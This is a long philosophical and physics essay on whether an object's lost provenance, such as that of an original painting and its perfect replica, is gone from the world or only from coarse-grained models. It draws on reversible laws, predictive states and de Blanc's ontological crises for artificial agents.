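# Lost provenance: whether an object's history is missing from the world or only from our models of it

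## What does it mean to say that an object's provenance has been lost?

The provenance of an object is how it came to be and what has happened to it since. Art dealers, archivists and archaeologists trace it, and some objects owe most of their value to it. Suppose a painter finished a landscape in 1890 and a workshop made a copy last year. The pigments, the cracks in the varnish and the apparent age of the linen all match, and no other test on the canvases tells the two apart. Such a copy is a replica, an object that matches the original in every property anyone tests on the object itself but has a different history. A museum that owned both would still want to know which one was painted in 1890.

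*Art and authenticity* (2012) reports five experiments by Newman and Bloom on why people value originals over duplicates. Participants read about an original object, such as a painting or a piece of furniture, and a duplicate of it. The experiments also varied how the two came about. The results suggested that people value an original artwork more because they regard it as a unique creative act and because the artist had physical contact with it. Both are facts about the past, and if a replica were good enough, a chemist examining only the canvas could not confirm either.

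Physicists can describe such a pair finely or coarsely. The fine description is the microstate, the complete physical state of a system, down to every particle or, in quantum theory, the full quantum state. In classical mechanics the microstate of a gas of n molecules is a single point x in a space of 6n dimensions, with three numbers for the position of each molecule and three for its momentum. A macrostate describes the same gas by a few large-scale quantities such as volume and temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) sets out how the two relate. Each microstate x has exactly one macrostate M(x), so the macrostate cannot change unless the microstate does. The reverse does not hold: swap the positions and momenta of two molecules, and the gas has a new microstate with the old macrostate. Very many microstates therefore share a macrostate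 M, and together they make up its macro-region,

X_M = {x such that M(x) = M}.

Coarse-graining replaces a microstate x with M(x), or more generally with any description that treats many microstates as one. The landscape and its replica share a macrostate for whatever quantities the laboratory measures, but their microstates may differ.

Whether the difference can matter to an agent depends on its world model, or ontology, which is the set of states and laws it uses to represent the world. The agent's utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent values it, and de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, defines that function on the states within the ontology. Suppose a thief swaps the two canvases overnight. If the agent's model contains only macrostates of the gallery, it represents the gallery before and after the swap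 as the same state, so the utility function must assign both the same number. The agent cannot want the original back on its old wall, because its model has no state in which the original is missing from that wall.

### Three things "lost" can mean

When someone says the landscape's history is lost, they may mean that it is gone from the world, gone from a model of the world, or impossible for anyone to recover.

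A history is lost from the world if no physical difference remains anywhere, in the canvas or outside it, between a world where the landscape dates from 1890 and one where it dates from last year. The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz held that facts whose effects have all disappeared pass from the actual to the merely possible. Del Santo and Gisin (2022), in *The open past in an indeterministic physics*, built a toy model with a similar result. They assume that a finite volume can hold only finite information and that the universe is finite, so it stores at most N bits, roughly half about the past and half about the future. As time passes, information about new events replaces information about the oldest ones. Once the information about a remote event is gone, each of the n alternatives that might have occurred has the same weight, 1/n, and there is no true answer to which one did. They say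 that the information itself "ceases to exist altogether", not just our knowledge of it. Their model makes an open past coherent, but it depends on a postulate about finite information that the standard theories do not contain. Spontaneous-collapse theories, which modify quantum mechanics so that the wave function collapses without any measurement, also destroy information, as Amadei, Liu and Perez (2019) note in *Unitarity and information in quantum gravity*.

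A history is lost from a model if the physical difference remains but the model cannot represent it. Amadei and colleagues describe how this happens for an observer with imprecise instruments, who can narrow the microstate only to a region of possible microstates. The region starts with a regular shape. Classical mechanics preserves its volume (Liouville's theorem) but not its shape, which can become so intricate over time that the observer can no longer distinguish points inside the region from their neighbors outside. The region then seems to the observer to have grown, although its exact shape still contains the missing detail. *From Three-Particle Dynamics to the Structural Origin of the Arrow of Time* (2025) makes the same point algebraically. A coarse-graining map φ sends many microstates x to one macroscopic value y = φ(x). Every trajectory of x has a time-reversed counterpart that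 the laws also permit, but y evolves in only one direction. These two facts are compatible because φ discards information.

An object's history is lost to investigators if it still makes a difference to the present state of the world but no one can retrieve it. The usual example is a fire. *Islands and Uhlmann phase* (2020) treats the burning of a diary as a map S from possible states of the diary to possible states of the ash and radiation. In quantum mechanics, S is in principle invertible. If R₁ is the procedure for reading the diary, then R₂ = R₁∘S⁻¹ recovers the text from the ash by first undoing the fire and then reading. In practice, nobody can measure the ash and radiation accurately enough to do this. Amadei and colleagues similarly argue that when a printed paper burns, its words persist in correlations among the molecules of the combustion gas as it spreads through the atmosphere,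 "hidden (to the point of becoming unrecoverable)". They concede that the physicist cannot prove this. Their account fits reversible laws and deserves about as much confidence as those laws do.

Ordinary speech doesn't distinguish between a record of an object's past and a microscopic encoding of it. A record is a present trace, such as a dated entry in a gallery's stock book, that someone can read from a small part of the world and whose correlation with a past event survives noise. A microscopic encoding is the way the full microstate fixes the past, whether or not anyone could read it. If a fire destroys the stock book, the record is lost, but under reversible laws the encoding remains.

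*The Evolving Block Universe and the Meshing Together of Times* (2014) takes the opposite side. It argues against the coarse-graining picture, claiming that no trace of a record is left once something overwrites it, and gives broken wine glasses, burnt books and extinct species as examples. These are good evidence that records perish, which nobody denies. They do not show that encodings perish too, because someone who believes in reversible laws would expect the same broken glass and ash.

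A readable past also does not require reversible laws. *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes* (Sober and Steel 2013) describes a system with two states, 0 and 1. If it started in state 0, it is in state 0 now with probability 0.96; if it started in state 1, it is in state 1 now with probability 0.98. An observer who finds it in state 0 cannot be certain that it started there, but this observation is 48 times as probable if it started in state 0 (0.96) as if it started in state 1 (0.02). A common convention counts any ratio above 8 as strong evidence. A world could therefore contain excellent records of its past even if its present state did not completely encode that past.

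### The argument that the loss lies in the model

The case for placing the loss in the model, and leaving the world intact, has four steps.

1. The basic laws of physics are reversible: two different microstates of the world never evolve into the same microstate.
2. So if two worlds have different histories, they are in different microstates now.
3. A predictive model merges some of these microstates, because the difference between them has no bearing on what it predicts.
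4. So when such a model fails to distinguish the original from the replica, the provenance has gone from the model and not from the world.

Premise 1 requires more than determinism. A deterministic law gives each present one future, but it can allow several pasts to lead to the same present. Suppose a rule sends a marble to the bottom of a bowl from wherever it is released. The rule is deterministic, but nobody can work out from the marble's final position where it started. (With a real marble, friction carries off the difference between starting points as heat.) Sober and Steel make this point about Laplace's demon, an imaginary intellect that knows every force and position and can see the past as well as the future. The demon can recover the past only if the map from past to present is one-to-one as well as deterministic. Recovering the past by running the present state backwards under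 the laws is called retrodiction. Amadei and colleagues count classical mechanics, field theory and quantum theory as reversible in this sense, as long as no one invokes wave function collapse at measurement.

The first two premises therefore raise the questions of whether reversible laws keep two histories distinct and where the difference between them is. The second question matters because premise 2 concerns the microstate of the whole world, so the difference may be in the canvas, the air of the workshop, or the memory of the person who mixed the paint.

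For the merging in premise 3, Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, supply an exact rule. They sort the possible pasts of a system, as an observer has seen them, into classes. Two pasts belong to the same class if and only if

Pr(future | past) = Pr(future | past′),

so that both give the same probabilities for all future observations. Such a class is a predictive state. No coarser sorting keeps all the predictive information, so an economical predictor has good reason to adopt this one and to drop every further distinction among pasts. If no future observation depends on which canvas dates from 1890, the two possible histories fall into one class. The condition is a strong one, since an old photograph of the painter's studio may always turn up. Why, then, does a predictive model drop an object's history?

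The conclusion in step 4 can also mislead. Shalizi and Moore argue that macrostates depend as much on the system's dynamics as on what observers can measure. If so, the merging is due partly to the observer and partly to the world, and "artifact" may be the wrong word for what coarse-graining does. Even if all four steps are sound, they don't settle how much of the history anyone can recover. That depends on how precisely one must know the present to run it backwards, and on whether part of the encoding is out of reach or too hard to decode.

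### Identical worlds with different histories

A more radical objection is that history is something beyond the present state, however completely that state is specified. The researcher Ege Erdil raised this objection in a forum question about path-dependent values, under which a situation's worth depends on how it came about. Erdil imagined someone cloning a person perfectly and then removing the original. Even if the resulting states of the world were identical, people with different histories in mind could disagree about who the survivor is. Erdil concluded that whether I am me depends on more than my own physical state or "even the world's current physical state".

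Under reversible laws, an object's history cannot be missing from the world. A world where the cloning took place and one where it did not had different microstates while the machine was running. Reversible laws never turn different microstates into the same one, so the two worlds differ at every later time, even if the only trace left by disposing of the original is in the motion of the surrounding air. So two worlds in exactly the same state today have exactly the same past.

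Weaker versions of Erdil's claim still hold. The clone's body might match the original's exactly, so a person's physical state, considered apart from the rest of the world, may well not determine who that person is. The two worlds might also match in everything that a human represents about them. If an agent's model is that coarse, a value about identity depends on more than the current state as the agent models it, and the path has to be included as an extra variable.

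Reversibility also doesn't settle what people value when they value an object's provenance. The world's exact physical state may determine which canvas dates from 1890, much as a fingerprint determines whose hand made it. But a collector may care about the painter's act, not the arrangement of molecules from which a demon that knew the exact state could infer it. Whether a utility function could be about the exact physical state remains an open question.

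The answer matters for an agent that changes its world model. Suppose the agent in the gallery begins with a model in which every object has a date and place of origin, and assigns high utility to states in which the 1890 canvas hangs in the museum. Later it adopts a model that predicts equally well with fewer states and leaves out these dates because none of its predictions depend on them. As de Blanc warns, the original goal may not be well defined in the new model, which lacks the distinction the goal depends on. Under reversible laws, the world's microstate still preserves that distinction, but the agent's utility function can't use it because its inputs are the states of the model, not the microstate.

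## Do reversible laws keep two histories apart, and where is the difference?

There is a short proof that reversible laws keep the landscape's history distinct from its replica's. Suppose one of the two hangs in the museum today and nobody knows which. Consider a moment last year when the workshop was painting the replica. Let O be the set of microstates the world could have been in at that moment if the museum's canvas is the original, and let R be the set if it is the replica. The canvas now in the museum was dry and hanging in someone's house in every state in O, but wet and on an easel in every state in R, so the two sets have no state in common.

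Let U be the evolution map, which takes each microstate at that moment to the microstate it has become by today. U(O) is then the set of present states that grow out of O, and U(R) the set that grow out of R. Suppose some present state w belonged to both. Then w = U(a) for some a in O, and w = U(b) for some b in R. Since O and R do not overlap, a and b are different states, and U has taken both of them to w. No one-to-one map does that, so there is no such w:

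if O ∩ R = ∅ and U is one-to-one, then U(O) ∩ U(R) = ∅.

The canvas's provenance is therefore a function of the world's present microstate. Applying the inverse map U⁻¹ to that microstate shows whether the earlier state was in O or in R. The proof sets no lower limit on how much the present states that evolved from O differ from those that evolved from R. The two sets may interleave so finely that a slight error about the present state leads to the wrong provenance.

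Wallace (2012), in *The Arrow of Time in Physics*, calls reversibility in this sense invertibility and distinguishes it from time-reversal symmetry. Laws have time-reversal symmetry if any process they allow could also run backwards. The Standard Model of particle physics lacks exact time-reversal symmetry because of some extremely weak interactions between quarks and leptons, but its evolution is invertible, so the proof still applies.

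### The classical and the quantum form

Albert (2000), in *Time and Chance*, uses the simplest case in Newtonian mechanics, a single particle with no forces on it. After a time T its position and velocity have gone from (x, v) to (x + vT, v), and subtracting vT from the new position gives the original one. This calculation requires the velocity. Two particles that start in different places with different velocities can be in the same place at time T, so even a perfect record of every position at that time would not determine the past.

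Liouville's theorem adds something to invertibility. Write q for a position, p for a momentum and H for the energy as a function of both. Hamilton's equations are dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q, so the divergence of the flow through the space of states is

∂²H/∂q∂p − ∂²H/∂p∂q = 0.

The flow is incompressible, so a region of states keeps its volume as it evolves. For a free particle, a square of starting states shears into a parallelogram of the same area. Martin, in *Probability as a Physical Motive*, infers constant volume from one-to-one evolution alone, but that doesn't follow. A rule that halves every velocity is one-to-one, yet it also halves every interval of velocities. Under that rule, all histories would approach rest and differ less and less. Liouville's theorem rules this out for a closed classical system, because states that converge in one direction must spread out in another.

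In quantum theory the evolution is unitary, which means that U†U = I. For any two states,

⟨Ua|Ub⟩ = ⟨a|U†U|b⟩ = ⟨a|b⟩,

so their overlap never changes. If the overlap is zero (the states are then orthogonal), some measurement on the whole system could in principle tell them apart with certainty. A world with a wet canvas on an easel and a world with a dry one in a house have an overlap extremely close to zero, and it stays exactly that close however long the two worlds evolve.

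### A world of three bits

A world of three bits is enough to see where the difference can go. Bit h is 0 if the canvas is the original and 1 if it is the replica. Bits r and s describe the surroundings at the start. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of h and of the other. One step of evolution gives

x = h + r, y = r + s, z = h + r + s (mod 2),

where "mod 2" means that 1 + 1 counts as 0. Let x be the canvas as it is now, y the heat in the gallery walls and z the light that has left the building.

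| Original: start (h r s) | Original: now (x y z) | Replica: start (h r s) | Replica: now (x y z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 100 | 101 |
| 001 | 011 | 101 | 110 |
| 010 | 111 | 110 | 010 |
| 011 | 100 | 111 | 001 |

Eight starting states lead to eight different present states, so the step is reversible. Its inverse is h = y + z, r = x + y + z and s = x + z. As the proof requires, no present state appears in both halves of the table. A world contains the original if y and z agree, and the replica if they disagree.

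No single bit gives any information about h. In each half of the table, x, y and z are each 0 twice and 1 twice. The pairs (x, y) and (x, z) each take all four possible values once in each half, so an investigator could examine the canvas and the walls together, or the canvas and the light, and learn nothing about h. Only y and z together determine h, and x adds nothing once they are known.

The canvas can even be in exactly the same state under both histories. When x = 0, two of the remaining worlds contain the original (000 and 011) and two contain the replica (010 and 001). A difference between two canvases also need not be a trace of their origins, because in this world a random r makes x vary for reasons unrelated to h. The canvas is uninformative about h only if nobody knows r. If a witness had noted that r was 0, we would know that x equals h and could read the history from the canvas,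 so knowledge of the surroundings can turn an uninformative object into good evidence.

### Heat, light and correlations

Cryptographers use the same arrangement in the one-time pad, invented by Gilbert Vernam in 1917 and described in Braunstein and Pati's *Quantum information cannot be completely hidden in correlations*. The sender uses a random key to decide which bits of a message to flip. Claude Shannon later proved that the encoded string alone contains no information about the message. The key contains none either, so the message exists only in the correlations between the two. In the three-bit world, y is the key and z = h + y is the encoded message.

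Quantum mechanics puts a limit on this kind of hiding. Braunstein and Pati's "no-hiding theorem" concerns an arbitrary quantum state that has vanished completely from one subsystem. Under unitary evolution the whole of it must then be in the remainder of the world, with none of it in correlations between the two parts. Provenance is a simpler matter, though. Which of two canvases is the original is a yes-or-no fact, and *Masking quantum information is impossible* (2016) confirms that classical information of this sort can be absent from both subsystems and present only in their correlations. The entangled states

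(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 and (|00⟩ − |11⟩)/√2

are an example. Either particle, examined alone, behaves like a fair coin in both states. Yet the two states are orthogonal, so a joint measurement can distinguish them.

The canvas might be one half of such a pair. If the rule were x = r and y = h + r, the canvas would be the key, useless alone but necessary for reading the walls. Research on heat flow gives some idea of where correlations usually end up. *Entropy Production in Open Systems* (2019) analyzes a small quantum system in contact with large heat baths. Unitary evolution leaves the fine-grained entropy of the whole unchanged, so thermodynamic entropy production must reflect something other than a rise in that entropy. Over a long time, most of it comes from the environment's displacement from equilibrium, because the system's size limits its correlation with the environment while entropy production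 can continue indefinitely. According to *Post-thermalization via information spreading in open quantum systems* (2020), for large baths this displacement consists mainly of correlations among the environment's own parts.

That resembles the three-bit world, where the surroundings together hold the information missing from the canvas. The resemblance is only suggestive, because these calculations concern small systems and count every correlation, including those unrelated to where an object came from.

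Light is a more familiar carrier of the difference. Hartle's *Quantum Pasts and the Utility of History* considers a millimeter-sized grain of dust deep in intergalactic space. Even there, about 10¹¹ photons of the cosmic background radiation scatter from it every second. If the grain could be in either of two places a millimeter apart, the radiation is in one of two nearly orthogonal states after about a nanosecond. A canvas in a lit workshop scatters vastly more light, and last year that light came from an easel in one history and from a wall in the other. Some of it has since left the Earth, which makes the history harder to recover but doesn't affect whether the difference exists.

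Martin adds that when a glass of water falls from a table and breaks, someone who found the right correlations in the spill could describe it briefly as the state that results from a glass falling off a table, instead of with an enormous list of molecular positions and momenta.

The same physics applies to a perfect forger, who would have to merge two distinct paths to bring canvases with different pasts into exactly the same state. *Notes on Landauer's principle, reversible computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (Bennett, 2003) describes the corresponding operation in computing, where merging two paths must raise the entropy of the apparatus or its environment. Each bit erased releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. The difference between the canvases has gone into that heat, though the amount is too small for a forger to notice.

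### Why labels on atoms cannot hold the difference

If a replica matches the original perfectly, their atoms can differ only by a bare label, such as whether a given carbon atom is number 7 or number 8. The match has to include isotopes, because a laboratory can tell carbon-13 from carbon-12. A complete list of which atom is where would still seem to distinguish the two canvases, since they are made of different atoms, but only by these labels.

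Standard quantum theory gives such labels no physical meaning. *Qualitative individuation in permutation-invariant quantum mechanics* (2014) quotes the physicists Messiah and Greenberg, who call permuting particles of one species "a mere reshuffling of the labels". It also quotes a textbook by Merzbacher that treats states differing only by such a permutation as the same state. *Indistinguishability* (2016) extends the claim to classical physics, arguing that only quantities that a permutation leaves unchanged are physically real. On that view, if two molecules of the same kind in a gas trade positions and momenta, the gas has a new microstate only in a description that numbers the molecules.

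The proof starts from two different states, so it does not apply when only the labels differ. If two supposed histories differ only in which atom has which number, they are the same history described in two ways.

*Quantum Haecceity* (2023) disputes this, arguing that exchanging two identical particles does change the physical situation. (A haecceity is a thing's bare identity, apart from all its properties.) When two electrons repel each other, there are two distinct ways for the incoming pair to become the outgoing pair, and the theory requires both in equal amounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity and Individuality in Quantum Theory* concludes that physics does not settle whether particles are individuals. But even if they are, having both permutations in equal amounts associates each electron label with the original canvas exactly as much as with the replica, so the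 labels cannot be used to establish provenance.

One can still say that the linen's atoms were once in a field of flax. That is a claim about the path they took through space, and different paths affect the air, the light and the people nearby differently. The proof does cover these differences in the microstate.

### What the argument depends on

The map is one-to-one only if it covers everything that interacts. In the three-bit world, a model that tracks only x merges the original with r = 0 and the replica with r = 1, because both give x = 0. The same happens to any real system that exchanges heat or light with its surroundings, so Hartle restricts true quantum retrodiction to closed systems. The Earth is not a closed system. In *Entanglement, Decoherence, and the fate of Jimmy Hoffa*, Bennett compares the entropy flowing through the Earth with the planet's storage capacity and concludes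 that most large-scale facts, such as the pattern of drops in last week's rain, soon become ambiguous "from a terrestrial perspective". This is consistent with the proof, which concerns the Earth together with everything that has left it. Wallace notes that even for closed systems, invertibility can fail at certain singularities in classical physics.

**The proof assumes no objective collapse.** *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (Walleghem, 2026) explains that textbook quantum theory has two rules of evolution. A closed system evolves unitarily, but a measured system jumps at random to a state with a definite outcome. If the jump is only a change in what the observer knows, the proof still holds. In objective (or spontaneous) collapse theories, the jump is a physical event. *An Introduction to the Foundations and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2026) describes one such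 theory, the GRW model, in which the wave function evolves unitarily until a random event multiplies it by a narrow bell curve with a random center and rescales the result. Consider the orthogonal states (|left⟩ + |right⟩)/√2 and (|left⟩ − |right⟩)/√2. A collapse centered on the left turns both into very nearly |left⟩. The curve's tails preserve a tiny |right⟩ component in each, but reversing the collapse would require its exact center, which the present state does not determine.

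Under such laws, the present might still contain excellent evidence about a canvas's past, as it did in Sober and Steel's two-state system, but this would no longer be guaranteed.

Experiments have ruled out some models in which gravity causes collapse, but not all. *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) reviews the searches. In Lajos Diósi's version, random noise jostles charged particles and makes them emit faint radiation, which is weaker for larger values of a length R₀ in the model. A germanium detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy ran for about 62 days and found no compelling excess of radiation, which put R₀ above 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ meters. The version with no adjustable parameter sets R₀ at about one eleventh of that limit, so the result excluded it. The XENONnT dark-matter detector has since raised the limit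 to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ meters. Larger values of R₀ remain possible, as do models whose noise is weaker at high frequencies. Roger Penrose's estimate of how quickly a superposition should collapse is untested, because it doesn't specify the dynamics and predicts no radiation.

Stephen Hawking calculated that a black hole slowly evaporates into radiation that does not depend on what fell in. If that were exactly right, and nothing remained after the evaporation, two different canvases dropped into the hole could leave identical worlds behind. Braunstein and Pati use their theorem to rule out the compromise that the information survives in correlations between the radiation and the interior of the hole, so either unitarity or Hawking's account of the radiation fails. *Black Holes are about Quantum Information* (2026) reports that more recent calculations with path integrals give results compatible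 with unitary evaporation.

Physicists lean the same way, though they don't all agree. For *Big Mysteries Survey*, Afshordi, Halper and colleagues (2026) asked 1,675 readers of *Physics Magazine* and members of the American Physical Society whether the information survives. 54.2% thought that it does, either in the radiation or in a remnant of the black hole, and 18.8% thought that it is lost. The survey was open to anyone online, so these percentages are only a rough guide to what physicists think.

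Some of the light that has left a gallery may eventually fall into a black hole. In the three-bit world, losing z alone would destroy the difference between original and replica. Such a loss usually matters less in real surroundings because, as Bennett points out, decoherence copies large-scale facts into the environment many times over. A lost photon matters only if the information it carried exists nowhere else.

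### One branch is not the whole state

If collapse never happens, a quantum measurement leads to several branches, each with its own outcome. In the many-worlds interpretation, all of these branches are real. In Afshordi and colleagues' survey, 11% of respondents chose this interpretation and 35.7% chose the Copenhagen interpretation. In a many-branch picture, the global state evolves reversibly, but a single branch does not.

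Suppose the workshop's owner let a quantum coin decide which canvas went to the museum. The world began in the state |a⟩, and unitary evolution gives

U|a⟩ = (|orig⟩ + |rep⟩)/√2,

where |orig⟩ is the branch in which the museum has the original and |rep⟩ the branch in which it has the replica. Some other starting state |b⟩, orthogonal to |a⟩, would have led to (|orig⟩ − |rep⟩)/√2. A curator in the first branch who takes |orig⟩ for the whole present and runs it backwards obtains

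U⁻¹|orig⟩ = (|a⟩ + |b⟩)/√2,

a superposition of the true starting state and one that never occurred. Hartle shows that the problem is general: correct probabilities for the past require the initial state as well as present data.

The difference between the canvases still survives, because the two branches are orthogonal and unitary evolution keeps them orthogonal. Adlam (2023), in *Disappearing Without a Trace*, cites a physical picture from Gell-Mann and Hartle in which every branching sends something like a photon or a neutrino off to infinity, in a different state for each alternative. That particle is part of the microscopic encoding even if nobody can catch it, so it need not be a record.

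The global state, however, does not determine which canvas the museum has, because it contains a museum with each canvas. The curator is asking about the canvas in one branch. Answering from physics alone would require the state of that branch and the initial state of the world.

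## Why does a predictive model drop an object's history?

A block slides across a table, slows down and stops. Ellis, in *Physics in the Real Universe*, uses this example to show how a coarse model loses the past. Let μ be the coefficient of friction, g the acceleration due to gravity, and x₀ and v₀ the block's position and velocity at time 0. For a block moving to the right,

v(t) = v₀ − μgt and x(t) = x₀ + v₀t − ½μgt²

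until it stops at time t* = v₀/(μg). (Ellis prints this fraction upside down.) From then on its velocity is 0 and its position is X = x₀ + v₀²/(2μg).

If μ = 0.5, a block that starts 41 centimeters to the left of X and slides toward it at 2 meters per second stops at X after 0.41 seconds. A block that starts 41 centimeters to the right at the same speed also stops at X after 0.41 seconds, and one that starts 10 centimeters away at 1 meter per second stops there a little sooner. While a block is moving, its position and velocity determine where it was a moment earlier. Once the three blocks have stopped, they all have the same values in the equations, v = 0 and x = X. Nobody can work out from these numbers which side a block came from or when it stopped.

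The table still differs, because friction has warmed the strip that the block slid over. Ellis notes that someone with a thermal camera could find the strip if they looked soon enough. The equations have no variable for the table's temperature, so they lose the block's direction at t*, while the table retains it for longer. Ellis adds that this heat soon dissipates irretrievably, and that no amount of microscopic data would later reveal when a broken wine glass fell. That is a reasonable claim about what investigators can find out, but under reversible laws the exact state of the world preserves the difference. Ellis's case that the history is lost from the world itself depends on wave function collapse.

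Dropping details can also ruin a forecast. Two wine glasses of the same shape, falling in the same way, break into different shards because of tiny defects in the glass, and a model without the defects cannot predict the shards. Ellis writes A for the averaging that turns a microstate into a macrostate, φ for the exact evolution and Φ for the coarse one. The coarse model is reliable only if

Aφ = ΦA,

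so that evolving the microstate and then averaging gives the same result as averaging first and then using the coarse law. A modeler therefore needs a rule for which details are safe to drop.

### Which pasts a predictor can merge

In computational mechanics, a theory of the smallest models that predict a process as well as possible, two pasts belong to the same predictive state if they give the same probabilities for all future observations. Shalizi and Moore use the same rule to define macrostates. In *Prediction, Retrodiction, and The Amount of Information Stored in the Present*, Ellison, Mahoney and Crutchfield (2009) call these predictive states causal states and note that, for forecasting, knowing the current one is as good as knowing the entire past.

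If a model covers only the block's position and velocity, every past that ends with the block at rest at X belongs to one predictive state. If the model also covers the readings of a thermal camera, pasts in which the block came from the left predict different readings from pasts in which it came from the right. These pasts stay in separate states until the warm strip fades, and then they merge. The block and the table behave identically under both models, which differ only in the observations they have to predict.

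The same test applies to the two canvases. Write h for the canvas's origin (1890 or last year) and m for everything else about the past that the model has registered. The model can drop the origin if, for every future observation f that it covers,

Pr(f | h = 1890, m) = Pr(f | h = last year, m).

Both histories then fall into one class.

Now suppose the gallery has a stock book that someone may open next year. What they read will depend on the canvas's origin, so the condition fails and an optimal predictor must keep h. If a fire destroys the book and every other record that could affect the model's observations, the condition holds again and the two histories merge. A predictive model therefore keeps an object's history as long as a record of it might still affect something the model has to predict. It has no predictive reason to keep a history that survives only in a microscopic encoding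 that will never affect its observations.

Merging also has a consequence for later evidence. Ellison and colleagues describe predictive states as shielding the future from the past: given the state S,

Pr(past, future | S) = Pr(past | S) × Pr(future | S).

If half of the canvases in a predictive state are originals, no later observation available to the model will change those odds. If a letter from the painter later shows whether a canvas is original, then the model's observations included letters, and it should not have merged the two histories.

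### What a predictive state keeps and the future does not show

A predictive state can contain more information about the past than the future will reveal. Computational mechanics uses two quantities to measure the surplus.

The statistical complexity C is the average amount of information, in bits, needed to specify which predictive state a process is in:

C = H[S] = −Σ Pr(s) log₂ Pr(s).

The excess entropy E is the mutual information between the whole past and the whole future. It measures how much knowing one of them reduces uncertainty about the other. The crypticity χ is the difference,

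χ = C − E.

*How Hidden are Hidden Processes?* (Mahoney, Ellison and colleagues, 2018) defines it equivalently as H[S | future], the uncertainty about the present state that remains once the entire future is known.

The Golden Mean Process, one of Ellison and colleagues' examples, is small enough to work through by hand. It generates random strings of 0s and 1s in which two 0s never occur in a row. After a 0, the next digit is always 1. After a 1, the next digit is 0 or 1, here with equal probability. Only the last digit matters for prediction, so there are two predictive states, A (the last digit was 1) and B (the last digit was 0). The process enters B only from A, and does so half the time, so Pr(B) = ½ Pr(A). This gives Pr(A) = 2/3 and Pr(B) = 1/3, and

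C = −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.9183 bits.

How much of this could someone recover from the future alone? With probability 1/3 the next digit is 0, and the state must have been A, because a 0 cannot follow another 0. With probability 2/3 the next digit is 1. That 1 is equally likely to have come from A (2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3) or from B (1/3 × 1 = 1/3), which leaves one full bit of uncertainty. Later digits don't help, because after a 1 the process is in state A whichever state it came from. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore

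χ = (1/3 × 0) + (2/3 × 1) ≈ 0.6667 bits,

and E = 0.9183 − 0.6667 = 0.2516 bits. An optimal predictor has to store 0.9183 bits about the past, although the whole future reveals only about a quarter of that. States A and B differ because a 0 might come next in A. When a 1 comes anyway, the difference leaves no trace in the string.

(Ellison and colleagues report a crypticity of about 1.333 bits for this process, because they add the corresponding quantity for running the process backwards. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2025), in *Taxonomy of Prediction*, define crypticity for one direction, as here.)

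Crypticity varies widely between processes that otherwise look alike. The Even Process produces 1s in runs of even length, separated by 0s. A predictor has to remember whether the current run is odd or even so far, which takes 0.9183 bits at the settings that Ellison and colleagues use, the same as in the Golden Mean Process. But this can always be worked out from the rest of the run, so none of the remembered information stays hidden. *Time's Barbed Arrow* (Crutchfield, Ellison and Mahoney, 2018) analyzes the random insertion process, which starts with a random bit. If the bit is 1, another 1 follows. If it is 0, a second random bit follows and then a 1.

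| Process | Statistical complexity (bits) | Excess entropy (bits) | Crypticity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.9183 | 0.9183 | 0 |
| Golden Mean | 0.9183 | 0.2516 | 0.6667 |
| Random insertion | 1.5219 | 1.2464 | 0.2755 |

The random insertion process also shows that a memory suited to prediction may be poorly suited to reconstruction. Crutchfield and colleagues calculate that reading the string backwards and inferring earlier digits from later ones as well as possible takes 1.8464 bits of memory, compared with 1.5219 bits for prediction. According to Jurgens and Crutchfield, processes generated by hidden Markov models (random processes with unobserved internal states) typically have finite excess entropy and infinite statistical complexity, a far larger gap than in any of these examples. A large gap can arise when a process looks almost perfectly random but has faint correlations over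 very long distances, because an optimal predictor must store them all for a tiny gain in accuracy.

A predictive model may need to store a canvas's provenance even if the canvas's future reveals almost nothing about it. Suppose that, because of an undetected flaw, the original has a 2% chance of cracking in the next decade and the replica a 1% chance, and that the model covers no other difference between them. An optimal predictor has to keep track of which is which, and this takes one bit if the two are equally common. Yet whether a canvas cracks reveals only about 0.001 bits about its origin. Nearly all the provenance in the model is therefore cryptic, meaning that it is stored but not revealed by what the canvas does. The predictor merges the two pasts and drops the provenance only if the origin doesn't change the odds of anything it predicts.

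### How removing variables creates memory

Physicists meet the same problem when they try to write a law of motion for only some of a system's variables. The pendulum is a simple case. Let r be its position and s its velocity, in units where

dr/dt = s and ds/dt = −r.

The present values of r and s determine the future, and nobody needs to know anything about the pendulum's history. Now suppose a model may use only the position. Integrating the second equation gives s(t) = s(0) − ∫₀ᵗ r(u) du, and substituting this into the first gives

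dr/dt = s(0) − ∫₀ᵗ r(u) du.

The equation now uses the initial velocity and all the positions since then in place of the velocity at time t. The pendulum itself has not changed, but a model without the current velocity needs the history because the history contains the information the velocity supplied.

The physicist Robert Zwanzig derived an equation of this form for statistical mechanics in general. Robertson (2018), in *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy*, sets out the derivation. It starts from a probability density ρ over all the microstates of a system, which evolves reversibly under Liouville's equation. A projection P then splits the density into a relevant part and an irrelevant part:

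ρ_r = Pρ, ρ_ir = (1 − P)ρ, ρ = ρ_r + ρ_ir.

The modeler chooses P. One choice, due to J. Willard Gibbs, is to divide the space of microstates into small boxes and replace the density in each box with its average. Then ρ_r gives the probability in each box, and ρ_ir describes how it is arranged inside the box. Another choice is to keep the probability that a single particle has a given position and momentum, and discard the correlations between particles. A third, for quantum systems, is to discard the interference terms.

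Rewriting Liouville's equation in terms of the two parts gives, with the clock starting at 0,

∂ρ_r(t)/∂t = F ρ_ir(0) + ∫₀ᵗ G(t′) ρ_r(t − t′) dt′.

This equation is exact, and as reversible as the equation it came from. It has the same two terms as the pendulum equation. The first contains the initial irrelevant details, which the operator F carries forward until they affect the relevant part. The second is the memory term. Some of the relevant density at the earlier time t − t′ passes into the irrelevant details, evolves there for a time t′, and then affects the relevant density at time t. The operator G(t′) describes this process, and the integral adds up the contributions from every t′.

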